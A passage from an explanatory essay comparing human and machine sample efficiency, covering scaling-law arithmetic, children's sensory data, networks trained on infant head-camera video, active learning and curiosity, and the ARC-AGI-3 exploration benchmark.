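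Patel uses this formula to estimate how much less data a model with unlimited parameters would need than a compute-optimal model, one that gets the lowest loss its computing budget allows. He arrives at a factor of about ten. The exact factor takes four steps to derive.

1. Training takes an amount of calculation roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, 1 per cent more parameters therefore means about 1 per cent less data.
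2. That change lowers the size penalty by about a per cent of its value and raises the data penalty by about b per cent of its value. At the best division of the budget the two effects cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. With unlimited parameters the size penalty disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
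4. B cancels, which leaves D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The saving depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for small and large compute-optimal models. Hoffmann's team estimated a at 0.3392 and b at 0.2849, which gives an 8.5-fold saving. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that these constants fitted the results badly, mainly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b, give a 7.1-fold saving. Changing either corrected exponent by its standard error of 0.02 gives a saving between 6.6-fold and 7.8-fold.

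The same equation shows what a finite increase in size would save:

| Parameters, compared with a compute-optimal model | Reduction in data, original constants | Reduction in data, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times as many | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

A network 15 times larger, as the brain is in Knoche's comparison, would need only about a quarter of the data. If the formula holds for brains, size can't explain why people would need thousands of times less data, let alone hundreds of thousands of times less.

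The result depends more on the constants than Patel suggests when he writes that different ones wouldn't change its nature. If both exponents were 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the need for data about a thousandfold. Both sets of estimates put the exponents well above 0.1.

The starting point matters more in practice. Companies often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. The corrected constants imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. If a model has trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter instead, its size penalty is much greater than its data penalty, and unlimited parameters would let it reach the same loss with about 160 times less data. Size therefore matters most where something forces the network to be small. Knoche's example is a Tesla, whose onboard computer can hold about 32 billion parameters.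 The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. But Hoffmann's team measured text prediction, and nobody has shown that driving follows the same curve.

The brain's ratio of synapses to data is also far outside the range anyone has measured. With 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words, a 20-year-old has half a million synapses per word. Even if sight, sound and touch added the equivalent of 100 billion tokens, there would be about a thousand synapses per token. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted poorly for only five models, the ones with the least data for their size, which had more than 2.5 parameters per token.

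*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on dividing a compute budget. But in *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula's errors grow when model size and data are badly out of balance, which also suggests caution at the extremes. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, also estimated from the results. Two models still have the same loss whenever those sums are equal, so the derivation above still works, but with newly estimated exponents.

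### If the brain follows a different curve

Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve from today's models. In the formula's terms, the brain might have a larger b, so that each doubling of data helps more, or a smaller B. With the corrected exponent, a B only 12.5 times smaller would let a learner reach the same data penalty with a thousandth of the data.

However, a different curve could have causes other than a better algorithm. Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison in which two types of neural network followed different curves, so the design of the learner matters. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which the best balance between parameters and data changed with the quality of the text. Richer experience could therefore shift the curve too, and so could a good prior. No one can yet say where a person belongs on this curve, because it measures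 next-token prediction, and people are worse at that than the models of 2022.

Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be an enormous language model, and that this would explain its sample efficiency. He doesn't believe it is one, because the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a world model, and has circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposes training networks with far more parameters than their data would seem to justify. He would train them on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, and change the parameters by unusually large amounts at each step. If he is right, experiments with ordinary training methods would underestimate the benefits of larger networks.

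### What would tell these views apart

If the brain has a much better learning algorithm, a machine running it should learn far more than today's networks from the same recordings, even though neither could choose what to watch. The strong version of the experience view gives no reason to expect that advantage.

If inherited structure matters most, adding a few built-in assumptions should make a machine learn much faster from the same experience, as it did for EMPA. People should also lose most of their lead over machines in a world where those assumptions are false, even if they can explore it freely.

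The size explanation holds only if larger networks keep reducing the data needed well beyond the sevenfold limit. Researchers could test this by training networks with hundreds of parameters per token, using both ordinary methods and Branwen's. Knoche also expects the remaining savings in data to require more computation. A program that learned as much as today's models from a human amount of text, with less computation than they use, would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

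## What bodies and senses add to learning

Comparing a model's tokens with a child's words leaves out almost everything a child takes in. If sight, sound and touch count as data, a child may have received as much data as a language model, or more. That would support the view that experience explains how efficiently people learn, provided that children can learn from most of this information.

### How much a child sees

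The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated a four-year-old's visual data in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard:

1. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them.
2. Each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second.
3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared this with 20 terabytes of text, or 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. By his count, the child had taken in 57 times as much data as the model.

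Knoche revised the calculation in June 2026. Koch and colleagues (2006) had measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Knoche adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. The total is 12 million bits a second, or about 300 terabytes over the 200 million seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake.

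He also updated the amount of text to 40 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters long, and each character adds only about one bit of information, because readers can largely predict the next letter from the ones before it. The text therefore contains 160 trillion bits, or 20 terabytes, and the child has seen about 15 times as much. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position and movement might double the child's total.

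The 15-fold figure is hard to interpret because Knoche removed most of the predictable part of the text but much less of the predictable part of what a child sees. The retina compresses its signals, but it can't use the fact that the kitchen looks much as it did yesterday to compress them further. At 12 million bits a second, one minute in that kitchen supplies as much information as 180 million tokens of text. That is more language than a typical 12-year-old has heard, yet nobody learns as much from the minute as from the 12 years of speech. Counting the text at its full storage size of two bytes a token would lower the ratio from 15 to about 4.

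Other estimates differ far more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts everything a person senses from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, a small fraction of a modern training set. By Knoche's figures, a 12-year-old has taken in the equivalent of 600 trillion tokens through vision alone. One reader of Knoche's essay cites a 2024 paper that estimates the senses take in a billion bits a second, about 80 times Knoche's rate for vision. Byrnes adds that leading models also train on images, which should count toward the machine's total. These totals can't show whether the child or the model has had more to learn from until someone can measure how much of the child's sensory data is new and useful.

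### Training a network on a child's view

Without settling this, researchers can test the strong version of the experience view by training a network on recordings of what a child sees and hears.

One collection of head-camera recordings, SAYCam, follows three infants from roughly 6 to 32 months. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), the families made one recording of about two hours each week. A head camera doesn't track the eyes, but it shows fairly closely where a child is looking. Eye-tracking studies cited in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) found that 80 per cent of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture.

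In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on these videos without the sound. The networks learned by matching altered versions of the same frame, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects or people. The researchers then froze each network and tested it on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining things. For most tasks, they added only a small layer trained on labelled examples. Each score below is a percentage of the score achieved by a network trained in the same way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

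| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (random connections) | 18.6 |

By LeCun's count of waking hours, the 194 recorded hours are between 2 and 3 per cent of what child S saw over those two years. An ordinary algorithm learned a good deal from this small sample, which supports the weak version of the experience view. But adding the other two children's videos hardly raised the score, and videos from cameras on adults' heads worked about as well as the children's. The average scores have a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between them mean little.

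A network that scores 70 doesn't have 70 per cent of a child's ability. Orhan and Lake point out that four- and five-year-olds have beaten highly capable computer vision models at difficult recognition tasks. Their own networks were also more sensitive to the background than the ImageNet network was, perhaps because the training data showed each object against too few backgrounds.

Learning words from such recordings is harder. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of pictures and speech from one SAYCam child. It learned to connect words with objects, but Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) say in *EgoBabyVLM* that it remains unclear how reliable and general such learning is. They ran a larger test with BabyView, a newer collection recorded by cameras fixed to the safety helmets of children from 31 families (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024, *The BabyView dataset*).

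Lin's team trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of these recordings. CLIP+ learns which words and pictures go together, and LLaVA learns to write the words that accompany a picture. For comparison, the team trained the same networks on videos from adults' head cameras, instructional videos, and photographs with written captions, keeping the numbers of pictures and utterances roughly similar.

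They also measured how closely the words in each collection matched the pictures. An existing model rated the similarity of each word-picture pair before and after the researchers shuffled the words among the pictures. The measure is near 0 if the real pairs score no higher than the shuffled ones, and near 1 if the two sets of ratings hardly overlap. The networks then answered questions about nouns, properties and grammar, using words from their own training material. Each question had two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

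| Training material | Match between words and pictures | CLIP+, per cent correct | LLaVA, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The networks trained on children's recordings did little better than guessing, even on words that appeared in their training data. Models trained on far more material from the web scored between 79 and 93 per cent. By this test, the networks trained on children's recordings learned almost nothing about what words refer to, whereas toddlers learn words every day from scenes like those in the recordings.

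The main difficulty seems to be that people rarely describe what a child is looking at. A parent may talk about lunch while the child stares at the dog. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analysed 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children, also found that close matches were sparse. Lin's team attached captions to the wrong photographs and confirmed that mismatches harm learning. CLIP+ still scored 61.2 per cent with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, and it fell to chance only when the team shuffled all of them. The network can therefore tolerate a lot of irrelevant speech, but the children's recordings probably contain too few good matches for it.

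Still, the test was harder for the networks than a comparison with toddlers suggests, because the networks had much less experience. By LeCun's count, 863 hours is about eleven weeks of waking life, whereas a child who understands a first word at ten months has been awake for about 3,300 hours, all in the same few places with the same few people. A baby with only 863 hours of experience would fail the test too. Long and colleagues found that scores on their own tests of vision and language rose as they added recordings, but stayed below those of networks trained on curated material.

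The networks also receive a poorer version of the speech the child hears. The software that transcribed BabyView for Long's team made about one error for every three words. Lin's team used different software and kept only the clearer utterances, which probably helped, but a transcript still leaves out tone of voice.

Lin and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more from such recordings. A network could follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger, or connect "we're going to the park" with the swings that appear ten minutes later. Better algorithms could do both with the existing videos. They also suggest connecting words to actions and their effects, but the videos give only a partial record of what the child touched and did. They have opened a public contest in which entrants may train only on BabyView. If somebody gets much closer to the web-trained models, the algorithm will have been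 the main obstacle. Continued failure could be due to either the algorithms or the data, because entrants can't add touch or let the network act.

The same study tested whether pictures help a network learn language. The researchers first trained networks on BabyView's text alone, then on text and pictures together. On tests of grammar and meaning, CLIP+'s score fell from 72.4 to 71.4 per cent and LLaVA's from 58.8 to 54.6. Even well-matched photographs brought no meaningful improvement in language. Adding pictures therefore does not automatically make a network learn language from less text, though a child may well use sight to understand speech.

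### Acting as well as watching

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) tried to separate the effects of acting and seeing in an experiment with pairs of kittens. They kept the kittens in darkness except for sessions in which one of each pair walked around inside a patterned drum. A harness and pivoting bar carried its partner around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop, but the kittens that were carried did not.

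*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that kittens need an active role to develop normal vision, but Held and Hein tested behaviour guided by sight. A passenger kitten might have seen the drop clearly but not learned which movement would take it over the edge. It might also have paid less attention to a view it couldn't change. The experiment is good evidence that some skills require practice in moving, which is less surprising than a general need to move in order to see. It provides very little evidence about learning words or facts.

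As human babies learn new movements, what they see changes. *ModelVsBaby* describes head-camera recordings that, in the earliest months, show mostly faces, ceilings and other big, stable things. Once babies can sit, reach and crawl, objects come and go more quickly and scenes become more varied. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views of the toys were more varied than the parents'. When the researchers imitated this variety in training images, a network learned to recognise objects more reliably.

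So movement can improve the data, and a network can then benefit from that data without moving. This makes it harder to say how much babies gain from acting itself. Crawling babies are also older than babies who can't crawl yet, so a difference between them may come from age. The experiment with transparent and opaque buckets avoids that problem because all the babies were the same age and the researchers chose which bucket each one got.

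People also use a lot of data to learn some bodily skills. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, found that toddlers take thousands of steps and fall dozens of times a day. Most keep practising like this for months. This practice is part of the prior that a teenager brings to a first driving lesson. Engineers can give a robot comparable practice by running many simulated bodies at once, so toddlers' advantage over machines may be smaller in learning to move than in learning words.

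### People who lack some of this experience

Byrnes and Patel both use people who lack a major sense as evidence against the experience view. Byrnes says blind and deafblind people are about as competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He recalls that sight supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, but says he hasn't checked the figure and that people dispute how to calculate it.

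If Byrnes is right, a child born blind reaches normal intelligence with less than a hundredth of the usual data. By Knoche's totals, a sighted 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information as the text corpus contains, so a blind 12-year-old would have received less than a sixth as much as the corpus. But Knoche's guess that the other senses might double the total implies that sight supplies only about half. A blind child would then still receive about 15 times as much information as the corpus. The argument from blindness is therefore much stronger if Byrnes's figure is right than if Knoche's is.

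Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites a study, but psychologists have examined how blind children learn. *Language and Experience* (Landau and Gleitman, 1985) describes a blind child who learned to use even words such as "look" sensibly. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds lifted their faces. She had worked out a meaning that suited the way she explored, mostly from how other people used the word. Blindness does slow some early learning, though. Selma Fraiberg followed blind babies in the 1970s and found that they were late to reach for things and to crawl, since they couldn't see anything to reach for.

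These delays matter because the claim is about efficiency. An adult's intelligence shows what a person has learned but not how much experience it took. If blind children need longer to learn some things, then sight speeds up that learning, even if blind and sighted children end up equally capable.

Deafblind people would provide a stricter test, but Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then she had already had thousands of hours of ordinary experience. Children who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities with the same cause. Rubella during pregnancy, for example, can damage the brain as well as the eyes and ears. If such a child learns poorly, it's hard to tell how much is due to missing experience.

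Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But he gives no count of signs, and a deaf child whose parents sign can watch conversation for as long as a hearing child can listen to it. Deaf children who have no sign language and can't make out speech often have lasting difficulties with language because they miss out on conversation.

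Some children can see and hear but have never moved normally. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, in its severe forms from the first months of life. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested children and adolescents with the disease and found their general intelligence was in the normal range. A child evidently doesn't have to walk to develop ordinary intelligence. But the severity varies widely, so some of these children had walked, and many of the others could still use their hands. They could also influence what happened next by asking for things.

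Supporters of the experience view can reply that all of these people still have some interaction with the world. A blind child explores by touch, and a child who can't crawl can ask to be carried to the window. Keller's teacher spelled words into her hand while giving her the things they named. Smith and Gasser's finding that blind children develop comparable spatial concepts fits this reply. So does Turing's remark that education needs two-way communication more than legs or eyes.

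The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up much of the argument that people learn efficiently because they take in so much data. If touch and conversation can replace most of what the eyes supply, the petabyte of visual data can't be what makes people efficient. Frank offers two explanations based on experience, rich sensory data and conversation, and the evidence from blind people favours conversation. That evidence also fits Byrnes's view, because a very good algorithm might build much the same understanding of the world from whichever senses remain.

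### A machine that learns by moving

The Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California, has built a system called Monty that learns about objects by moving a sensor over them. Monty is based on a theory that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each learning models of whole objects from small glimpses and the movements between them. The theory concerns the brain's algorithm as well as its experience, and Byrnes shares the idea that the cortex is made of repeated learning units.

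Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty's sensor sees only a small patch at a time and measures the patch's colour, curvature and position in space. To learn a mug, Monty moves the sensor across it and stores what it senses at each point on a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object, it keeps a list of guesses about what the object is, which way it is turned and which part the sensor is on. Each movement tests these guesses. If the sensor moves to where a mug's handle should be and detects nothing, the evidence for a mug weakens and the evidence for an object without a handle, such as a soup can, grows.

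Monty correctly identified 98.6 per cent of objects in positions it had learned and 93 per cent in new positions. When the researchers also added errors to the sensor's readings and made every object the same blue, it still identified 73.1 per cent.

To see whether Monty needed less data, researchers compared it with a vision transformer, a standard neural network for images. After one view of each object, Monty correctly named about 50 per cent of them in new positions, against about 30 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch. Guessing would give 1.3 per cent. The transformer had gone through its pictures 75 times, and when it saw each only once, it hardly did better than guessing. After eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer already trained on 14 million other photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at identifying which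 way they were turned.

Movement alone doesn't explain these results. In the comparison with the transformers, Monty's sensor could turn but couldn't travel around an object to see the other side. Monty also has a built-in assumption that the transformer lacks, that an object is a rigid arrangement of parts in three-dimensional space. Both systems were given each object's identity and orientation during training, but only Monty was built to use that information to assemble the views into one map. Monty also learns differently, by storing each observation at the right place in the map. The experiment therefore changed the experience, the prior and the learning algorithm at once. A fairer test of movement would give the same system the same glimpses without information about how the sensor had moved between them.

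Another result suggests that movement partly makes up for a small field of view. The researchers gave Monty more sensors, each covering a different patch and sharing its estimates with the others, so that it got several views at once instead of one after another. It then needed far fewer movements to recognise an object and was about as accurate.

Monty also needed about 528 million times less computation to learn the 77 objects than the pre-trained transformer needed for all its training. Most of that difference comes from the transformer's pre-training on 14 million photographs, which taught it about thousands of other kinds of things. But Monty used far less computation than the transformer trained from scratch too, while learning more from each view. So in this narrow task, learning from less data didn't require the extra computation that Knoche expects.

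The task is very narrow, however. Leadholm and colleagues don't claim that Monty is better than other learning systems in general, and they haven't yet tested it without labels. Monty has learned only about single, still objects, and can't yet handle objects that move or consist of separate, recognisable parts. It also can't change anything in its surroundings, so it could map a transparent bucket but couldn't reach into one.

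## Whether choosing and ordering experience saves data

A learner that can move can also decide what to examine next. Choosing which data to get next is called active learning, and in simple cases mathematicians can calculate how much data it saves. Depending on the problem, it saves nearly all of the data or none.

### Why a chosen example can be worth more

Repeated halving, which took ten tries to locate the right mark on a dial, also works on a continuous range. Suppose seedlings die below a certain temperature and survive above it, and a gardener wants to locate that cut-off to within a thousandth of the range she thinks possible. If she always tests a seedling at the middle temperature of the remaining range, 1/2^n of the original range is left after n tests. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten seedlings are enough.

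If the weather sets the temperatures at random, she learns nothing new from most results, because only the nearest death below the cut-off and the nearest survival above it help to locate it. After n random tests, each of these is on average about 1/n of the range away from the cut-off, so she needs about 1,000 seedlings to locate it to within a thousandth. Locating it to within a millionth would take only ten more tests if she chose the temperatures, but about 999,000 more if they were random.

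Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* analyses the same problem for a learner that picks from examples it already has. The learner collects about 1,000 unlabelled examples, then asks for the labels, or right answers, for only ten. Choosing well reduces the number of labels it needs, but not the number of examples it sees. Similarly, a child may see a hundred animals and ask the names of only three.

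Choosing what to test helps much less when the target is rare. Suppose another plant grows only in a narrow band of temperatures, one thousandth of the full range. A test outside the band shows only that the band isn't there, so the gardener will need about 500 tests on average to find it, however cleverly she chooses. Dasgupta proves that active learning brings no real improvement for targets like this. If the band covers a quarter of the range, she will hit it after about four random tests and can then find each edge by halving, which takes about two dozen tests in all. A neighbour who tells her one temperature at which the plant grows would save her hundreds of tests for the narrow band but only about four for the wide one. Teaching can therefore help more than free choice when useful examples are hard to find.

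*The true sample complexity of active learning* replies that such pessimistic results need careful interpretation, because active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially. The gardener needs the same amount of data to find the band, however precisely she later wants to know its edges. If she wants enough precision, she saves more data locating the edges than she used to find the band. But this is little help to a learner who needs only a rough answer soon.

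Simple halving fails after a single wrong answer, because the learner never returns to the half it has discarded. A safer method keeps every possibility and adjusts the probabilities after each answer. If one answer in five is wrong, the first answer makes the favoured half 80 per cent likely. The learner then asks about the point that divides the total probability equally. If the lower half is favoured, that point is 31 per cent of the way along the range, compared with 25 per cent under simple halving.

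Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, give a guarantee for a slightly modified version of this method. If each answer has the same chance e of being wrong, then after n questions

average error ≤ 2 × r^n, where r = √(1/2 + √(e(1 − e))).

The error still shrinks exponentially, but more slowly as e grows. With one answer in five wrong, the formula guarantees an average error of a thousandth after about 144 chosen questions. A companion formula shows that any method using random examples would need at least about 350. With two answers in five wrong, the figures rise to about 1,500 chosen questions and 1,450 random examples, so the formula no longer guarantees any saving at that precision. Real mistakes are also often concentrated among borderline cases, which are the ones a halving method selects.

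### Questions that watching can't settle

No amount of passive observation can answer some questions about causes. Suppose a toy has a red light and a blue light that always come on together. The red light may switch on the blue one, the blue may switch on the red, or a hidden timer may control both. A child would see the same thing in all three cases, so she could watch for a year without finding out which is true. If she switches on the red light by hand and the blue one stays dark, she immediately rules out the first possibility.

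Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2013), in *Modeling active learning decisions during causal learning*, add that an intervention helps only if the learner changes the right variable. Pressing a third button that isn't connected to either light wouldn't help. Learners can also learn from other people's interventions, as when a child watches her brother switch on the red light or someone reads a report of the result. Language models are trained on a great many descriptions of experiments, which may be why they can answer so many questions about causes without any physical experience.

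### Whether people ask good questions

Castro and colleagues tested whether people get the saving that the theory predicts. They told 33 students that the shapes on a screen were alien eggs. Spiky eggs usually hatched into snakes and smooth ones into birds, and the students had to find the point between spiky and smooth where the likely animal changed. Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next, 13 saw random eggs, and six saw eggs chosen by a computer using the method above. Each student completed five sessions of 45 eggs, and the share of misleading results was different in each session.

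When few results were misleading, the students who chose their eggs made clearly better guesses than those who saw random ones. At the highest noise level, the two groups were indistinguishable. Castro and colleagues also measured how fast the choosers' errors shrank, which gives the following comparison:

| Misleading results | Questions needed to halve the error, by the formula | Questions the students needed |
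|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 22 |
| 1 in 20 | 4 | 17 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 19 |
| 1 in 5 | 13 | 23 |
| 2 in 5 | 140 | 140 |

The students were therefore about ten times slower than the formula when every answer was correct, and simple halving would have been even faster than the formula. Eyesight may be part of the reason, because the students could only just distinguish eggs that were 6 per cent of the range apart, and four perfect halvings would have reached that limit. In the last row they matched the formula, but at that rate 45 questions reduce the error by only about a fifth.

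The students who saw random eggs did even worse compared with theory. At two noise levels, their guesses did not reliably improve as they saw more eggs. Choosing may therefore help partly because people have difficulty using random examples, a difficulty a machine might not share. The six students who saw the computer's eggs did well even when many results were misleading, but most noticed that the eggs were converging on the answer and copied the latest one.

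A second line of experiments tests whether the benefit comes from the data or from the act of choosing. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared people who chose their examples with partners who saw the same examples in the same order. Participants learned to predict which of two channels a television antenna would receive from its size and angle. *Modeling Active and Passive Hypothesis Testing in Category Learning with ACT-R* (Dohnke and Russwinkel, 2026) reports that the study's 240 participants went through eight rounds, each with 16 antennas to learn from and 32 to classify. When the rule depended on size alone or angle alone, people who chose their antennas learned more than people who saw random ones. Choosing made little difference when the rule combined size and angle.

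MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. Among 52 participants learning the simpler kind of rule, those who chose their antennas were on average 0.73 standard deviations more accurate than those who saw random ones, compared with 0.47 in the original study. In a second, larger experiment, partners who saw the choosers' antennas again learned less than the choosers. This time choosing also helped with the combined rule, though less than with the simpler one.

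Markant and Gureckis attribute the partners' disadvantage to differences in what each person is trying to find out. Someone who suspects that size matters will compare two antennas of slightly different sizes, but a partner who suspects that angle matters learns little from seeing the same comparison. A network trained on video from a child's head camera is in a similar position to the partner, because the child looked at whatever would answer her own questions. The experiments give some support to the complaint that such networks get an unfair test. But the human partners still learned something, so this disadvantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap between those networks and toddlers.

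Asking good questions also depends on already knowing something. MacDonald and Frank had some people see random antennas before choosing their own, and had others choose first. Those who saw random antennas first went on to choose more informative ones and improved more. This fits Dubey's disguised video games, where people who couldn't use their usual assumptions explored almost at random.

### What children choose to look at

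Babies can choose some of what they see by looking away. Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) showed about 70 babies aged seven and eight months animations in which toys appeared from boxes. A statistical model estimated how predictable each event was from what the baby had already seen. Babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. The same researchers later found this pattern with sounds. Babies may learn most from moderately predictable events, but the experiments measured only attention.

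Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) measured learning directly across four experiments with 110 babies aged 11 months. Some babies saw a toy roll down a ramp and stop at a wall, while others saw it apparently pass through. The researchers then showed the babies that the toy made a certain sound. Only the babies who had seen the impossible event gave evidence of learning this. In another experiment, babies who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, whereas those who had seen one float in the air tended to drop it, seemingly to test the property that had surprised them.

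Jasmin Perez and Feigenson (2022) found that babies lost this extra interest in a toy once they had seen an explanation for its behaviour. This result supports the original interpretation but comes from the same laboratory. Effects in infant research often shrink when other laboratories repeat the work. When 67 laboratories jointly tested babies' well-known preference for the sing-song speech adults use with them, they confirmed it, but the effect was only about half the size earlier studies had suggested.

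Surprise is an imperfect guide to what is worth learning, since a coin toss stays surprising however many you watch. Francesco Poli and colleagues (2020) therefore tested whether eight-month-olds follow learning progress, meaning how much their predictions are improving. The babies watched sequences in which a shape kept appearing in one of several places on a screen. Each sequence favoured one place, some more reliably than others. The researchers calculated how much each appearance should change an ideal learner's expectations. Babies were more likely to keep watching when there was more to learn, even after the researchers accounted for how surprising each appearance was.

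In a later study, Poli and colleagues (2025) gave 102 four-year-olds a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. The children preferred characters that were new to them or on which they were making progress. Those who cared most about progress also learned more, but this is a correlation and may only mean that quick learners enjoy making progress.

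None of these infant studies measured how much data curiosity saves, and one experiment with older children suggests that it can have a drawback. Eric Schulz and colleagues gave 110 children aged seven to 11 and 50 adults a grid of hidden rewards and 25 clicks to find the best ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* reports that children tried more different squares and sought out the ones they were least certain about, but adults scored higher. Nearby squares had similar rewards, and adults were better at using one result to predict its neighbours. Schulz's team concluded that adults learned faster and children explored more, though, as Gopnik argues, exploring widely may benefit a child over a whole childhood.

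### Curiosity as a reward for a machine

Programs that learn from reward have trouble when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. A program that presses buttons at random rarely reaches the key, so it gets almost no information about which actions to repeat.

Engineers can add a reward for exploring. The simplest version rewards novelty by giving the program a bonus for reaching a situation and shrinking that bonus each time it returns. Another version rewards prediction error. The program predicts what it will see after each action and gets a larger bonus when it is wrong, which sends it towards parts of the game it can't yet predict.

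Both rewards fail if something is always unpredictable. Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. Each new picture was a surprise, so the program earned its bonus by staying in front of the screen, and its progress through the maze slowed greatly. Markant and Gureckis (2014) report a milder version of this weakness in people in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*.

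Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap in principle. A program watching random channels makes large errors that never shrink, so it gets no reward and moves on. But progress is hard to measure, because the program must judge from a few noisy results whether its predictions are improving, separately for each kind of activity. A curious learner therefore needs a way to measure progress in addition to an ordinary rule for adjusting its connections.

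Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, shows that such rewards can make difficult games learnable, though with far more practice than a person needs. It combined a bonus for situations that were new within the current game with one for situations that were new over its whole training, and it learned when to explore and when to play for points. It was the first program of its kind to score above a human reference player on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass that standard on the game it learned most slowly. At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years of continuous play, whereas the human player had practised for about two hours. A successor from 2022 cut the requirement about 200-fold, to some 75 days, which is still much longer than the human player practised.

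### Exploring unfamiliar games without a childhood

The best recent test of exploration in machines is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game is a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player must press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The designers assumed only very general knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

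The score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish each level:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If a good human player needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine scores 1 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Because exploratory actions count too, five extra experiments on a level that takes a person 10 actions lower the score from 100 to 44 per cent. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats exploration as a trade-off between speed and depth, and connects it with active learning in which the learner asks questions by making moves.

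The human standard comes from ten members of the public who tried each game without having seen it before. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it independently. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. So the claim that people can solve all the games means that some people can solve each one, and a person picked at random might score well below 100 per cent.

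In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the 55 games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models. Finishing only the easy first level of a five-level game at human efficiency earns 6.7 per cent for that game, so a model would score about 0.50 per cent overall if it did that in four games and scored zero on the rest.

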